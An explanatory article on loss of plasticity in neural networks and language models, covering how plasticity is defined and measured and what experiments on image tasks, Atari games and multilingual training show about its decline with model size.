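# Whether AI systems stay able to change their behaviour under continued training

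## Continued training and the capacity to change

In machine learning, plasticity is how well a trained system can still learn something new from a fixed amount of further training. Developers now train the same AI system repeatedly, but neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, sometimes learn less well after long training than they did at the start. Researchers call this decline loss of plasticity.

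Training on several languages could help a language model learn another, since some of what it learns about one language carries over to the next. It could also leave the network in a state from which it learns slowly. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested this with small models. They trained each model on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how fast it improved, and discarded the copy. In most of their models, the earlier training at first helped with learning Vietnamese and later hindered it.

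A developer may also want to remove a behaviour from a model. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models from GPT-5.1 onwards used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. The company traced the habit to a round of training that accidentally gave high rewards to answers mentioning such creatures. Undoing the effects of earlier training in a case like this depends on how far and how readily the model's behaviour shifts when training continues.

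### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple non-linear function between layers. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. A large model has billions of weights, which store everything it has learned in training. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

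The loss is a score for how wrong those probabilities are. For a language model it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model put on the token that did come next: 1.39 if that token had a 25% chance, 0.69 at 50%, zero at certainty. The aim of training is a low average over all the data:

L(θ) = E[ ℓ( f(x; θ), y ) ]

Here θ stands for all the weights, x for the text so far, y for the true next token, f(x; θ) for the model's prediction, ℓ for the loss on that prediction, and E for the average.

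To bring the loss down, the training program computes its gradient, which tells for every weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight alone grew a little. It then moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction. That is one gradient step:

θ(new) = θ(old) − γ ∇L(θ(old))

Here ∇L is the gradient, and γ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.5 whose gradient is 2 becomes 0.498. The program estimates the gradient from a small batch of data, takes the step, and repeats with the next batch. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues needed 9,537 steps of about half a million tokens each to process 5 billion tokens.

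Most developers of language models use a refinement of this rule called AdamW. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. The first divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's usual size, so how far the weight moves depends more on the learning rate than on the gradient. The second, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

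Learning rates are much lower in later rounds of training than at the start. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used 0.001 for the largest of their models. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports training the open model of that name, which has 7 billion weights, at a rate of 0.000025 on example answers and 0.000001 on preferences between answers. Bigger models need smaller rates, so size accounts for some of the gap. Still, a model that barely changes in a late round of training may simply have received very small steps, which is one reason the definition of plasticity fixes the amount of further training.

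### The stages of a language model's training

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the training time. The network starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, often examples of good answers to requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers call all training after pre-training "post-training".

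The Allen Institute for AI publishes the whole training sequence for its open models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens rich in code and mathematics, and then training on long documents so the model can handle long inputs. Post-training follows, with fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning (the model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer) and reinforcement learning. Every stage after the first trains a network that earlier stages have already shaped. For a model with 32 billion weights, the whole sequence took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and post-training took about 9 of those days.

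Developers increasingly repeat continual pre-training, instruction tuning and alignment to keep deployed models current, as *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) describes. Ordinary pre-release tests are of little help in predicting how the next round will go, because they score the answers a model gives at one point in time. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) points out that two models with identical answers therefore get identical scores, even though the next round of training may change one far more than the other.

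### Training, conversation and forgetting

A model's behaviour can change without any change to its weights. OpenAI used both training and a written instruction to curb its models' habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures. In training, it removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees who tested it in Codex, the company's coding tool, noticed the goblins at once. So OpenAI added an instruction to the text that Codex places before every conversation. This left the weights unchanged, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for users who prefer the original behaviour.

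A model can pick up a task from examples or instructions in its input while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. The effect lasts as long as the text stays in the input. Some newer systems extend this effect by saving notes, past experience and reusable procedures outside the model and loading them again later. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, finds that they adapt mostly in this way and much less through gradient steps. Such a system can change its behaviour from week to week while its weights stay the same, so its adaptability is weak evidence of how the underlying model would respond to training.

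Forgetting also involves the weights, but it affects old abilities rather than plasticity, the ability to keep learning. When a neural network learns a second task, the gradient steps can overwrite what it needed for the first, often so abruptly that researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A network can forget badly and keep its plasticity if it learns its hundredth task as fast as its first but loses the ninety-ninth. It could also retain everything it learned but take longer over each new task. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) regard loss of plasticity as the more fundamental and less well known of the two problems.

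Poor performance on an old task is also weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish the body of a network, which builds an internal representation of the text, from its head, the last layer, which turns that representation into an answer. Much of the forgetting they measured came from a head that no longer matched the body. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), a speech model relearned a language it had seemingly forgotten somewhat faster than models that had never been trained on it. Effects of old training can remain even when they don't show in a model's answers, so a company that tries to train a habit away may not have fully removed it.

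### The stability–plasticity dilemma

A model uses the same weights for old and new abilities. When a developer trains it on Vietnamese alone, the loss contains no term for English, so a gradient step that improves the model's Vietnamese can worsen its English. Larger steps teach the new language faster but put the old ones at more risk. Researchers call this tradeoff the stability–plasticity dilemma, where stability means maintaining performance on what the system learned before.

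The dilemma arises in ordinary fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, note that limiting how far fine-tuning moves the weights reduces the damage to earlier abilities but also restricts what the model can learn. Developers can soften the conflict by mixing some old data into the new, penalising changes to important weights, reserving separate parts of the network for separate tasks, or steering updates into directions that matter little for the old tasks. The strictness of the trade-off is less settled than the name suggests. Kim and colleagues found it consistently when they measured how cleanly the network's body separated categories of text, but inconsistently when they measured the model's answers.

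Loss of plasticity is a separate problem from this dilemma, despite the shared word. In the dilemma, a developer accepts some loss of old abilities to gain new ones. A network that has lost plasticity learns new things less well than it would have earlier in its training, or in bad cases less well than a fresh network, even if the developer is willing to give up all its old abilities. The Vietnamese experiment isolates this problem, because the copy is discarded afterwards and it doesn't matter what it forgets. The usual solution is to train a fresh network. Dohare and colleagues describe collecting new data and occasionally training a new network from scratch as the most common strategy when data change over time. Doing this repeatedly is expensive for a model that takes two months and a thousand processors to train.

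### Words from biology

Evolutionary biologists have long studied a related question, which is what lets a population keep adapting and what holds it back. In their terms, an organism's genotype is its genetic constitution, in practice its DNA. Its phenotype is its observable characteristics, which depend on both its genotype and its environment. A mutation is a change in the DNA. Heritable variation means differences between individuals that pass to their offspring through the genes. Selection happens when some of those variants leave more offspring than others and so become more common in the next generation.

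*The Genomic Code* (2024), a paper on how genomes specify organisms, compares a model's weights to a genotype, its behaviour to a phenotype and its training to evolution. The paper notes two differences. Training uses backpropagation (the procedure that computes the gradient), whereas evolution works through variation followed by natural selection. Each new model also starts from random weights, whereas each new organism inherits a genome that evolution has already worked on. In continued training, the difference in mechanism remains, but the difference in starting point largely disappears because a model enters fine-tuning with the weights from the stage before.

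The term "plasticity" can mislead because biologists use it differently from machine-learning researchers. In biology, phenotypic plasticity is the capacity of a single genotype to produce different phenotypes in different surroundings. The water flea *Daphnia*, for example, grows a protective helmet and a tail spine only when it detects chemicals from its predators. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) compares this response to in-context learning, in which the input changes but the weights stay fixed, and compares changes in the weights to evolution. By this comparison, biological plasticity corresponds to adaptation within a conversation, while plasticity in the machine-learning sense is closer to evolvability, a population's capacity to produce heritable variation that selection can use. The comparison is imperfect because biologists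 also count an animal's learning during its life as phenotypic plasticity, as *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* explains, and such learning can leave lasting changes, which a prompt does not.

### How the question arose

Psychologists were the first to study loss of plasticity in neural networks, because they wanted to know why people name early-learned words faster than late-learned ones. Ellis and Lambon Ralph (2000), in *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity*, reproduced the effect in small neural networks and attributed it to a gradual reduction in the networks' plasticity. In the same year, Smith, Cottrell and Anderson showed in *The Early Word Catches the Weights* that the patterns a network learns first keep the lowest error even when it sees all the patterns from the start. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition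 through Neural Language Models* (2024) traces the idea back to work by Munro in 1986.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, studied a practical question in deep learning, whether a company that receives new data every day could save effort by continuing to train yesterday's network, called a warm start. The continued network fitted its training data as well as a fresh one but did worse on images it had not seen. They noted that this does not contradict the known benefits of pre-training when data for the new task are scarce. Other groups found similar effects under other names, among them intransigence, critical learning periods, primacy bias and capacity loss, until "loss of plasticity" became the umbrella term around 2023, as *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) recounts. Dohare, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues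 (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, then argued from results in image recognition and reinforcement learning that standard methods lose plasticity in general.

Nearly all of this work used networks far smaller than a modern language model, and little of it used text. In 2025 Springer and colleagues brought the question to language models and found that longer pre-training can make the fine-tuned model worse, though part of what they measured was damage to old abilities. In 2026 Han and colleagues traced differences in plasticity to a pre-training setting, and called research on language models' plasticity underdeveloped. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) reports only a limited loss when a model is fine-tuned on a few tasks in a row. The Vietnamese experiment of the same year ran for far longer, but its largest model had 314 million weights, not counting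 its vocabulary table, which is about a hundredth the size of the larger *Olmo 3*.

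## What plasticity means and how it is measured

Researchers agree that plasticity concerns learning something new through further training, but they test for it in different ways. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that measure how fast a network learns, how well it performs after a fixed amount of training, or how it compares with a network that starts from random weights. The same network can pass one of these tests and fail another. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways a network can fail to learn. It may be unable to fit the new data, take much longer to fit them, or fit them but do poorly on examples it has not seen.

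### Fitting new targets

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, test whether a network can still change its answers in arbitrary directions. They take a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from some point in its training, and assign a new target value to every input. The targets come from a second network with random weights, whose output they multiply by 100,000 and pass through a sine function, so the targets are close to random. The checkpoint then gets 2,000 gradient steps to fit them. Its plasticity is

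P(θ) = b − E[ ℓ(θ*) ]

Here θ* stands for the weights after those steps, ℓ for the remaining loss, E for the average over many sets of targets, and b for the loss of a simple baseline, such as always predicting the average target. A network that fits the targets perfectly scores b, and one that does no better than the baseline scores zero. To measure how training has changed plasticity, Lyle and colleagues subtract the untrained network's score from the checkpoint's. b cancels out in the subtraction, and a negative result means the network has lost plasticity.

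Researchers test plasticity by training the network, because its size is a poor guide to what it can still learn. A network with a billion weights may be able to represent a huge range of functions, but training cannot reach them by gradient steps if all the network's units are saturated, meaning that their output no longer changes with their input.

Random targets also give no checkpoint an advantage, because nothing it learned earlier helps it fit them. But fitting them is pure memorisation, which is very different from learning a real task such as Vietnamese. On a real task, checkpoints start from different losses, and one that starts low has less room to improve. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the drop in loss by the starting loss, so a fall from 4.0 to 3.0 counts as 0.25.

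Even that is not quite fair for text, because no model can predict every next word and some loss always remains. Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, count only the loss that the network could in principle get rid of:

ρ = 1 − (L_after − L*) / (L_before − L*)

L* is the lowest loss that any setting of the network's weights could reach on the task. Plasticity is the average of ρ over many tasks for a fixed amount of training. This definition distinguishes plasticity from expressivity, which is what the network could represent under the best possible weights. But L* is very hard to determine for a large language model.

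### Generalising after fitting

The warm-started networks that Ash and Adams studied fell short only on unseen images, so a test of how well they fit their training data would have missed the problem. Berariu and colleagues measure this shortfall as a generalisation gap, the difference in performance between a pre-trained network and a fresh one on unseen examples. They trained networks on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, and then on all of it. With one common optimiser, five to ten passes through the first half were enough to produce a gap. They set no limit on the number of gradient steps, so their measure does not capture speed, and a network with no gap could still learn slowly.

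*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) calls trainability, the ability to keep lowering the training loss, a prerequisite for generalisation. But trainability does not guarantee generalisation. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) notes that a trainable network can still overfit, meaning it learns quirks of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) therefore scores reinforcement-learning agents separately on whether they kept learning on the data they collected and whether that learning carried over to altered test conditions.

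### Speed of learning on a probing task

In the Vietnamese experiment, Vietnamese was the probing task, a held-out task that serves only to measure plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues checked the copy's loss every 95 steps on text that they had kept out of its training. Plotted against the number of steps, these validation losses form a falling curve. The area under the curve, or AUC, is small if the loss falls early and large if it stays high. They probed after every cycle of eight languages and compared each result with the one after the first cycle:

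100 × (AUC_k / AUC_1 − 1)

AUC_1 is the area after the first cycle and AUC_k is the area after cycle k. Lower loss is better, so a positive number means that the model learns Vietnamese less well than it did after the first cycle, and a negative number means that it learns it better. For example, if the average loss over the probe was 3.00 after the first cycle and 3.03 after a later one, the result is +1%. A model that goes from −1.5% to −1.0% still learns better than it did after the first cycle, but it has begun to get worse. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues date the onset of plasticity loss from the point where the number starts to rise.

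Researchers can also skip the probe and record how well the network learns each new task in its ordinary training sequence. This works only if the tasks are equally hard. *Local Redundancy* (Cheng, 2026) could use this method because each of its 3,000 tasks was to tell apart two image classes picked at random, so later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones. Languages differ in difficulty, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used a fixed probe.

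Even when the probe task stays the same, earlier training can give a model a head start on it. Models learned Vietnamese better if they had just trained on English and worse if they had just trained on Japanese, and these differences often hid the smaller effect of plasticity loss. When the team probed more than once per cycle, they did so only after Russian, Chinese and German, which help with Vietnamese to a similar degree. They also reset the optimiser's running averages before each task, so that outdated averages could not explain slow learning.

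### Performance after fine-tuning

Han and colleagues measure plasticity by fine-tuning a model on a task and then testing it on that task, counting a better result as higher plasticity. This measure is the closest to what a developer wants to know. For reasoning tasks, their scores include the share of questions the model answers correctly in one attempt and the share it answers correctly at least once in sixteen attempts.

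This measure does not separate what the model learned in fine-tuning from what it already knew. Han and colleagues partly address this problem. Some of their models did better after fine-tuning than others that had a lower loss after pre-training, so lower pre-training loss cannot explain those results.

*AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) also uses performance to measure plasticity, because nobody has found a cause of plasticity loss that could be checked for directly. It defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a fresh network. This standard is sensible for the small control tasks in the paper, but it is probably too lenient for language models. A fresh language model has to learn everything about text from scratch, so a pre-trained one could lose much of its plasticity and still benefit more from further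 training than the fresh one.

### Estimates without further training

Training a copy at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for signs of plasticity in the network itself. They count dormant units (units with almost no activity compared with the rest of their layer), measure the size of the weights, or compute the rank of the network's internal representations, which is roughly the number of independent features in them.

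Wang and colleagues proved that a network can be unable to learn a task even when its representations have a high rank. They constructed a network that represents nearly all its inputs distinctly but gives two of them the same internal representation, and a task that requires opposite answers for those two. No gradient step changes this network, whatever the learning rate, while a wide enough random network almost certainly solves most of the task in one step. They built the example to prove that such failures are possible, so it does not show how often they happen in practice.

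Cheng bases his measure of plasticity on the range of predictions a network can reach with one tiny gradient step. He estimates this range by feeding the network synthetic images, sampling labels from its own predictions, and computing the average squared length of the gradient. Of the five indicators he compared, this one best predicted accuracy on the next ten tasks. But after he removed the general trend over the task sequence, its correlation with accuracy was only 0.089, against 0.073 for distance from the initial weights and 0.034 for dormant units. Because these correlations are so weak, anyone who needs to know a particular model's plasticity still has to train a copy of it.

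### Two checkpoints, several answers

Training a copy does not settle the matter either, because the same pair of learning curves can support opposite conclusions. In an invented example, a team trains copies of two checkpoints of the same model on the same amount of Vietnamese. The earlier checkpoint's loss falls from 4.0 to 3.0. The later one starts at 3.5, because it was trained on more text in other languages, and ends at 3.1.

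| Measure | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | More plastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in loss | 1.0 | 0.4 | Earlier |
| Drop as a share of starting loss | 25% | 11% | Earlier |
| Final loss | 3.0 | 3.1 | Earlier, narrowly |
| Average loss, if both curves are straight lines | 3.5 | 3.3 | Later |
| Average loss, if both curves fall steeply at first | 3.10 | 3.14 | Earlier |

The average loss is the area under the curve divided by the length of the probe. If the loss falls in a straight line, the AUC formula gives 100 × (3.3 / 3.5 − 1) = −5.7%, an apparent improvement. This is because the later checkpoint had a head start from learning other languages, which kept its loss lower for most of the probe. The last row is for curves that fall faster at first, with only a tenth of each drop remaining on average over the probe. The head start then has little influence on the average loss, and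 the formula gives +1.3%. A longer probe can have the same effect, because the early steps make up a smaller part of it.

Final loss and drop in loss can also rank checkpoints differently. If the later checkpoint had ended at 2.9, it would have had the lower final loss even though its loss fell by only 0.6.

The checkpoints can be compared from the same loss, 3.5, where the later one began. The earlier one had to use part of its training to get there from 4.0, and it still finished with a lower loss. From 3.5 onwards, its loss therefore fell further in less training, whatever the shape of the curves. This suggests that the later checkpoint has lost plasticity and that its head start hides part of this decline. This is not proof, because two models with the same loss may have different things left to learn. The later checkpoint may still be the better choice for a developer who only wants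 good Vietnamese after a very short round of training.

### Already right, or quick to forget

A model may also fail to change because it has nothing left to learn. If it already predicts the probing text as well as possible, it does very well on final loss and on area, but its drop in loss is zero, the same as for a network that cannot learn. Wang and colleagues set the gain to zero when the starting loss is zero, and Rosseau and colleagues define their measure only for tasks where some avoidable loss remains. With either choice, we still can't tell whether the model could learn something else. Probing with something that no checkpoint has mastered avoids this problem. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues chose Vietnamese partly because it is unrelated to the eight training languages.

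A network that learns any new task within a few steps but loses everything else it could do would count as highly plastic by all the measures above, and a probe would not reveal the loss. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) uses one number for forgetting and another for intransigence. Forgetting is the network's best past performance on an old task minus its present performance. Intransigence is the inability to learn a new task, measured against a reference model trained on all the data together.

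Suppose the network's accuracy on an old task falls from 90% to 20% as it learns a new one, on which it reaches 88% and the reference model reaches 90%. Forgetting is then 70 points and intransigence is 2 points. The network's average accuracy is 54%, the same as that of a network with 88% on the old task and 20% on the new one, which retained the old task but learned the new one poorly.

### Information from observations to actions

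In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define plasticity as how much an agent's observations influence its actions. The definition applies to any agent that receives observations and takes actions, and it doesn't depend on a loss or score. An agent that always does the same thing has no plasticity, even if it is always right.

They measure influence as information. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If an agent sees a fair coin land and names the side, the observation removes one bit of uncertainty about its action. Over a longer exchange, influence runs both ways, because actions affect later observations. Directed information picks out one direction. At each step it counts what the observations so far reveal about the current action, beyond what the agent's earlier actions already reveal:

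I(O_1:n → A_1:n) = Σ_i I(O_1:i ; A_i | A_1:i−1)

O stands for observations, A for actions, the vertical bar for "given", and the sum runs over steps 1 to n. Abel and colleagues extend this to any stretch of observations, from step a to step b, and any stretch of actions, from step c to step d. The plasticity of an agent λ relative to a set S of environments is then

plasticity(λ, S) = max over e in S of I(O_a:b → A_c:d)

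The maximum is reached in the environment e that influences the agent most. Empowerment is an older idea that covers the opposite direction, the influence of an agent's actions on its later observations. For one agent in one environment, it is I(A_a:b → O_c:d).

An environment also receives signals and sends signals back. Its inputs are the agent's actions, and its outputs are the agent's observations. Swapping the labels gives the paper's main result:

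plasticity(agent) = empowerment(environment)

The agent's empowerment likewise equals the environment's plasticity. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, each player is the other's environment, so the influence of Bob's play on Alice's is both his empowerment and her plasticity. The equality follows almost directly from the definitions. It means that plasticity in this sense depends on the environment as well as the agent, because an environment that offers no information reduces any agent's plasticity to zero.

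An agent's own plasticity and empowerment also limit each other. Abel and colleagues prove that the information flowing from actions to observations and the information flowing back add up to the total information that the two sequences share. That total has a ceiling m, which depends on the length of the exchange and the number of possible signals, so

empowerment(λ, e) + plasticity(λ, e) ≤ m

With two possible actions and two possible observations, m is one bit per step. The paper's example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the far-left room, a coin flip decides whether the light is on, so the mouse can learn from the light but cannot control it. In the far-right room, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light. The limit applies to one exchange over the same stretch of time, so an agent can have high plasticity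 in one period and high empowerment in another.

The definition is hard to apply to continued training. It counts any influence on actions, so even a language model with fixed weights is plastic, because it answers different questions differently. It also assigns zero plasticity to every agent in a deterministic environment, such as training on one fixed sequence of text. To get a positive value, one would have to choose the training data at random and measure how much the choice affects the model's later answers. Abel and colleagues leave efficient ways of estimating their measure to future work.

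### Behavioural plasticity

Abel and colleagues look at what an agent does, although they note that the same mathematics could track its internal state instead. Continued training raises a similar choice, because a developer may care less about new skills than about how often a model does something it can already do. Behavioural plasticity is the change in the probability of a class of behaviour per unit of further training:

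behavioural plasticity = | p_after(B) − p_before(B) | / n

Behavioural plasticity is how much a given amount of training changes the frequency of a behaviour, such as mentioning goblins. The frequency is the share of answers to a fixed set of prompts that show the behaviour. If 500 training examples cut this share from 30% to 5%, behavioural plasticity is 5 percentage points per 100 examples. The result depends on the prompts, the learning rate and the training data, so these must be the same when comparing two models. It can also depend on the direction of the change, since a habit that is easy to train in may be hard to train out.

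Behavioural plasticity can be high in a model that has almost lost the ability to learn new skills. Suppose a model uses a goblin metaphor with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s is a score that the network computes. At s = 0, the probability is 50%. If the whole network is frozen except for one number that is added to s, lowering that number by 3 brings the probability below 5%, so training can nearly eliminate the habit. But the model could not learn Vietnamese, because that would require new computations in the frozen part of the network.

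Conversely, a model might learn Vietnamese quickly and keep its goblin habit, because the gradient from ordinary Vietnamese text does little to change that habit. A developer therefore cannot use a Vietnamese probe to predict how easily a habit will train away.

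## Evidence that long training reduces plasticity

Researchers first showed a clear loss of plasticity in small networks that learned hundreds or thousands of short tasks in a row. Earlier signs of this loss had other possible explanations. In 2023, Dohare and colleagues discussed one such case, an image-recognition experiment in which the network gained new outputs with every task. Most of the apparent loss disappeared when the experimenters removed the old outputs, and the experiment covered only ten tasks.

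### Thousands of image tasks

Dohare and colleagues built a much longer sequence of tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two randomly chosen kinds of object apart, so later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones. The team trained a small network on 1,200 images of each pair, going through them 250 times, and tested it on 200 others before training it on the next pair. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network (one with no non-linear functions between its layers).

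The learning rate affected when the decline began, but no rate the team tried prevented it. At 0.01, the network's accuracy was highest on the first two tasks and later fell below the linear network's. At lower rates, accuracy rose for a while before falling. The team averaged the results over 30 runs, and one member reproduced them independently to rule out a programming error.

In 2024, Dohare and colleagues added a test closer to how a company might extend a working system. They trained a network on five classes of small images, then on ten, and so on up to 100, keeping the old classes in the training data. Accuracy falls in such a test even if the network loses no plasticity, because it has more classes to tell apart, so they compared each result with that of a new network trained from scratch on the same classes. The continued network was more accurate at first, fell behind after about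 40 classes, and ended 5% below the new one.

They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, using PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that developers also apply to language models. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the robot walked worse and worse after successive changes. It also failed when the friction stayed the same. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. Even with constant friction, the training data changed, because a robot that walks differently has different experiences to learn from.

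In the ImageNet tasks, a penalty on large weights was enough to keep the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks.

### Atari games in rotation

In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a game-playing agent called Rainbow on five Atari games in rotation, with 20 million frames of play per visit. Rainbow did fairly well on its first visit to each game. On later visits it learned more slowly and usually finished with a lower score, and eventually it did not improve at all.

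Forgetting alone cannot explain this. An agent that forgot a game completely between visits but kept its plasticity would relearn it as well as it did the first time, but Rainbow did worse. Abbas and colleagues used Rainbow's first-visit score as the standard for every later visit instead of training such an agent. This is reasonable because a reset agent would start from scratch each time.

Some of these experiments took 50 days and two billion frames, so the team could run each only five times. They say the results demonstrate that such failures can happen but do not establish that they always will.

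The result also depended on how much the games differed. When Abbas and colleagues rotated through variants of a single game instead, they found clear loss of plasticity in only one of three games, the paddle-and-ball game Breakout. The largest drops were mostly in variants that let the player catch or steer the ball. In Freeway, the agent recovered faster on later visits and beat its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, it kept performing well in all variants but one.

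### Gradual changes

The usual experiments switch abruptly between unrelated tasks, so they may exaggerate the loss of plasticity if larger changes do more harm. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) tests this by inserting intermediate tasks between the old task and the new one.

In one experiment, a network learned random labels for images of handwritten digits, and each new task gave the same images new random labels. When the labels changed abruptly between tasks, the network's accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. In the gradual version, each image's label shifted in small steps from the old label to an even spread over all labels, and then to the new label. In the gradual version for text, the experimenters replaced a growing share of the old examples with new ones.

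Smaller steps preserved more plasticity. With a single jump, accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 tasks on the digits and about 12 tasks on decoding a cipher. Adding a halfway step reduced the drop but did not prevent it. With 50 steps of 2% each, accuracy stayed nearly perfect in both cases, although a slight loss appeared after task 35 in the main digit experiment.

The paper explains this by how far the best weights move when the task changes. If they move only a little, gradient steps can follow them from one solution to the next, whereas a jump may leave the network stuck near a poor solution. The proof describes each small change as

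L_new(θ) = L_old(Wθ)

where W is a matrix that barely changes the weights θ. It also requires the network to settle near a solution before the next change comes. Real tasks need not be related in this way, so the proof explains why gradual change can help without guaranteeing that it will.

The text experiments used artificial text and only the first block of a small language model. They do not show how much plasticity a language model loses when trained on real text, or whether it loses any when the data do not change.

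### Eight languages in cycles

The multilingual experiment of June 2026 addresses both questions. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million weights (not counting the vocabulary table), and kept the networks' proportions nearly the same so that size was the main difference. They trained the models on the eight languages for up to 48 cycles, with 40 billion tokens per cycle, and ran the Vietnamese probe after each one.

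Every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, while the model with 83 million weights improved until the seventh. Larger models also improved more before they declined. The area under the Vietnamese loss curve, where lower is better, fell by about 0.5% in the model with 53 million weights and by more than 1.5% in the largest.

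Each language had a training set of 100 billion tokens, so the models had to reuse text after the twentieth cycle. But even the largest model began to decline in its fifteenth cycle, so running out of new text did not start the decline.

The effects are small, a few per cent or less. When the average loss is about 3, a 1% rise means the model gives the correct token about 3% less probability. For comparison, the probe loss of the model with 27 million weights was 2% higher just after training on Japanese than just after training on English. Size mattered far more, as this model's loss, averaged over the eight preceding languages, was 12% lower than that of the model with 5 million weights. These models had become slightly less efficient learners, whereas the Atari agent stopped improving altogether.

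Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues then trained the models with 5, 12 and 27 million weights on a constant mixture of all eight languages. All three again became worse at learning Vietnamese, and the smallest declined sooner than the largest. This matters for pre-training, which normally uses a broad mixture of text rather than one language after another.

Plasticity seemed to decline more slowly with the mixture. After 475 billion tokens of mixed text, the model with 27 million weights did worse on Vietnamese than it had at its first probe. With language cycles, this happened after 320 billion tokens. The difference fits the finding that abrupt changes make the loss of plasticity worse. The comparison is rough because the first probe came after 5 billion tokens in one case and 40 billion in the other, and a baseline from earlier in training is easier to stay above.

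### When the decline begins

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues studied how the onset depends on model size by finding the point at which each model learned Vietnamese best. They measured this point in tasks, each consisting of 5 billion tokens of one language. The last two columns below follow from their counts, and the bottom two rows are predictions from the formula they fitted to the other eight rows.

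| Weights | Onset, in tasks | Tokens at onset | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion | 6,100 |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion | 2,500 |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion | 2,900 |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion | 2,300 |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion | 5,000 |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion | 3,200 |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion | 2,900 |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion | 1,900 |
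| 1 billion (predicted) | 360 | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion (predicted) | 1,800 | 9 trillion | 1,300 |

The formula is

T = 1.3 × 10^−5 · P^0.8269

where P is the number of weights outside the vocabulary table and T is the task at which the decline begins. For a billion weights, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, so T is about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For seven billion weights, the same calculation gives about 1,800 tasks, or 9 trillion tokens.

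Doubling a model's size raises the predicted onset by only 77%, because the exponent is below one. Multiplying T by 5 billion tokens and dividing by P gives the number of tokens per weight at onset:

tokens per weight = 65,000 · P^−0.1731

Larger models can train for longer before they begin to lose plasticity, but this training time grows less than proportionally with model size. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that increasing model size delays the loss of plasticity but does not prevent it.

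The measured onsets support this less firmly than the formula suggests. Tokens per weight go up and down in the table, with a high value at 53 million weights, and much of the overall fall comes from the smallest and largest models. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so it is only 1.7 standard errors below one. With eight models, that is too little to rule out an onset growing in proportion to size.

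The predictions for large models are even less certain. A model with a billion weights is about three times the size of the largest one tested, and a model with seven billion is 22 times the size. The predicted onset for the seven-billion-weight model, 9 trillion tokens, is 15 times the latest onset in the experiment. A standard 95% confidence range calculated from the eight onsets is about 0.8 to 4 trillion tokens for a billion weights, and about 2.4 to 34 trillion for seven billion.

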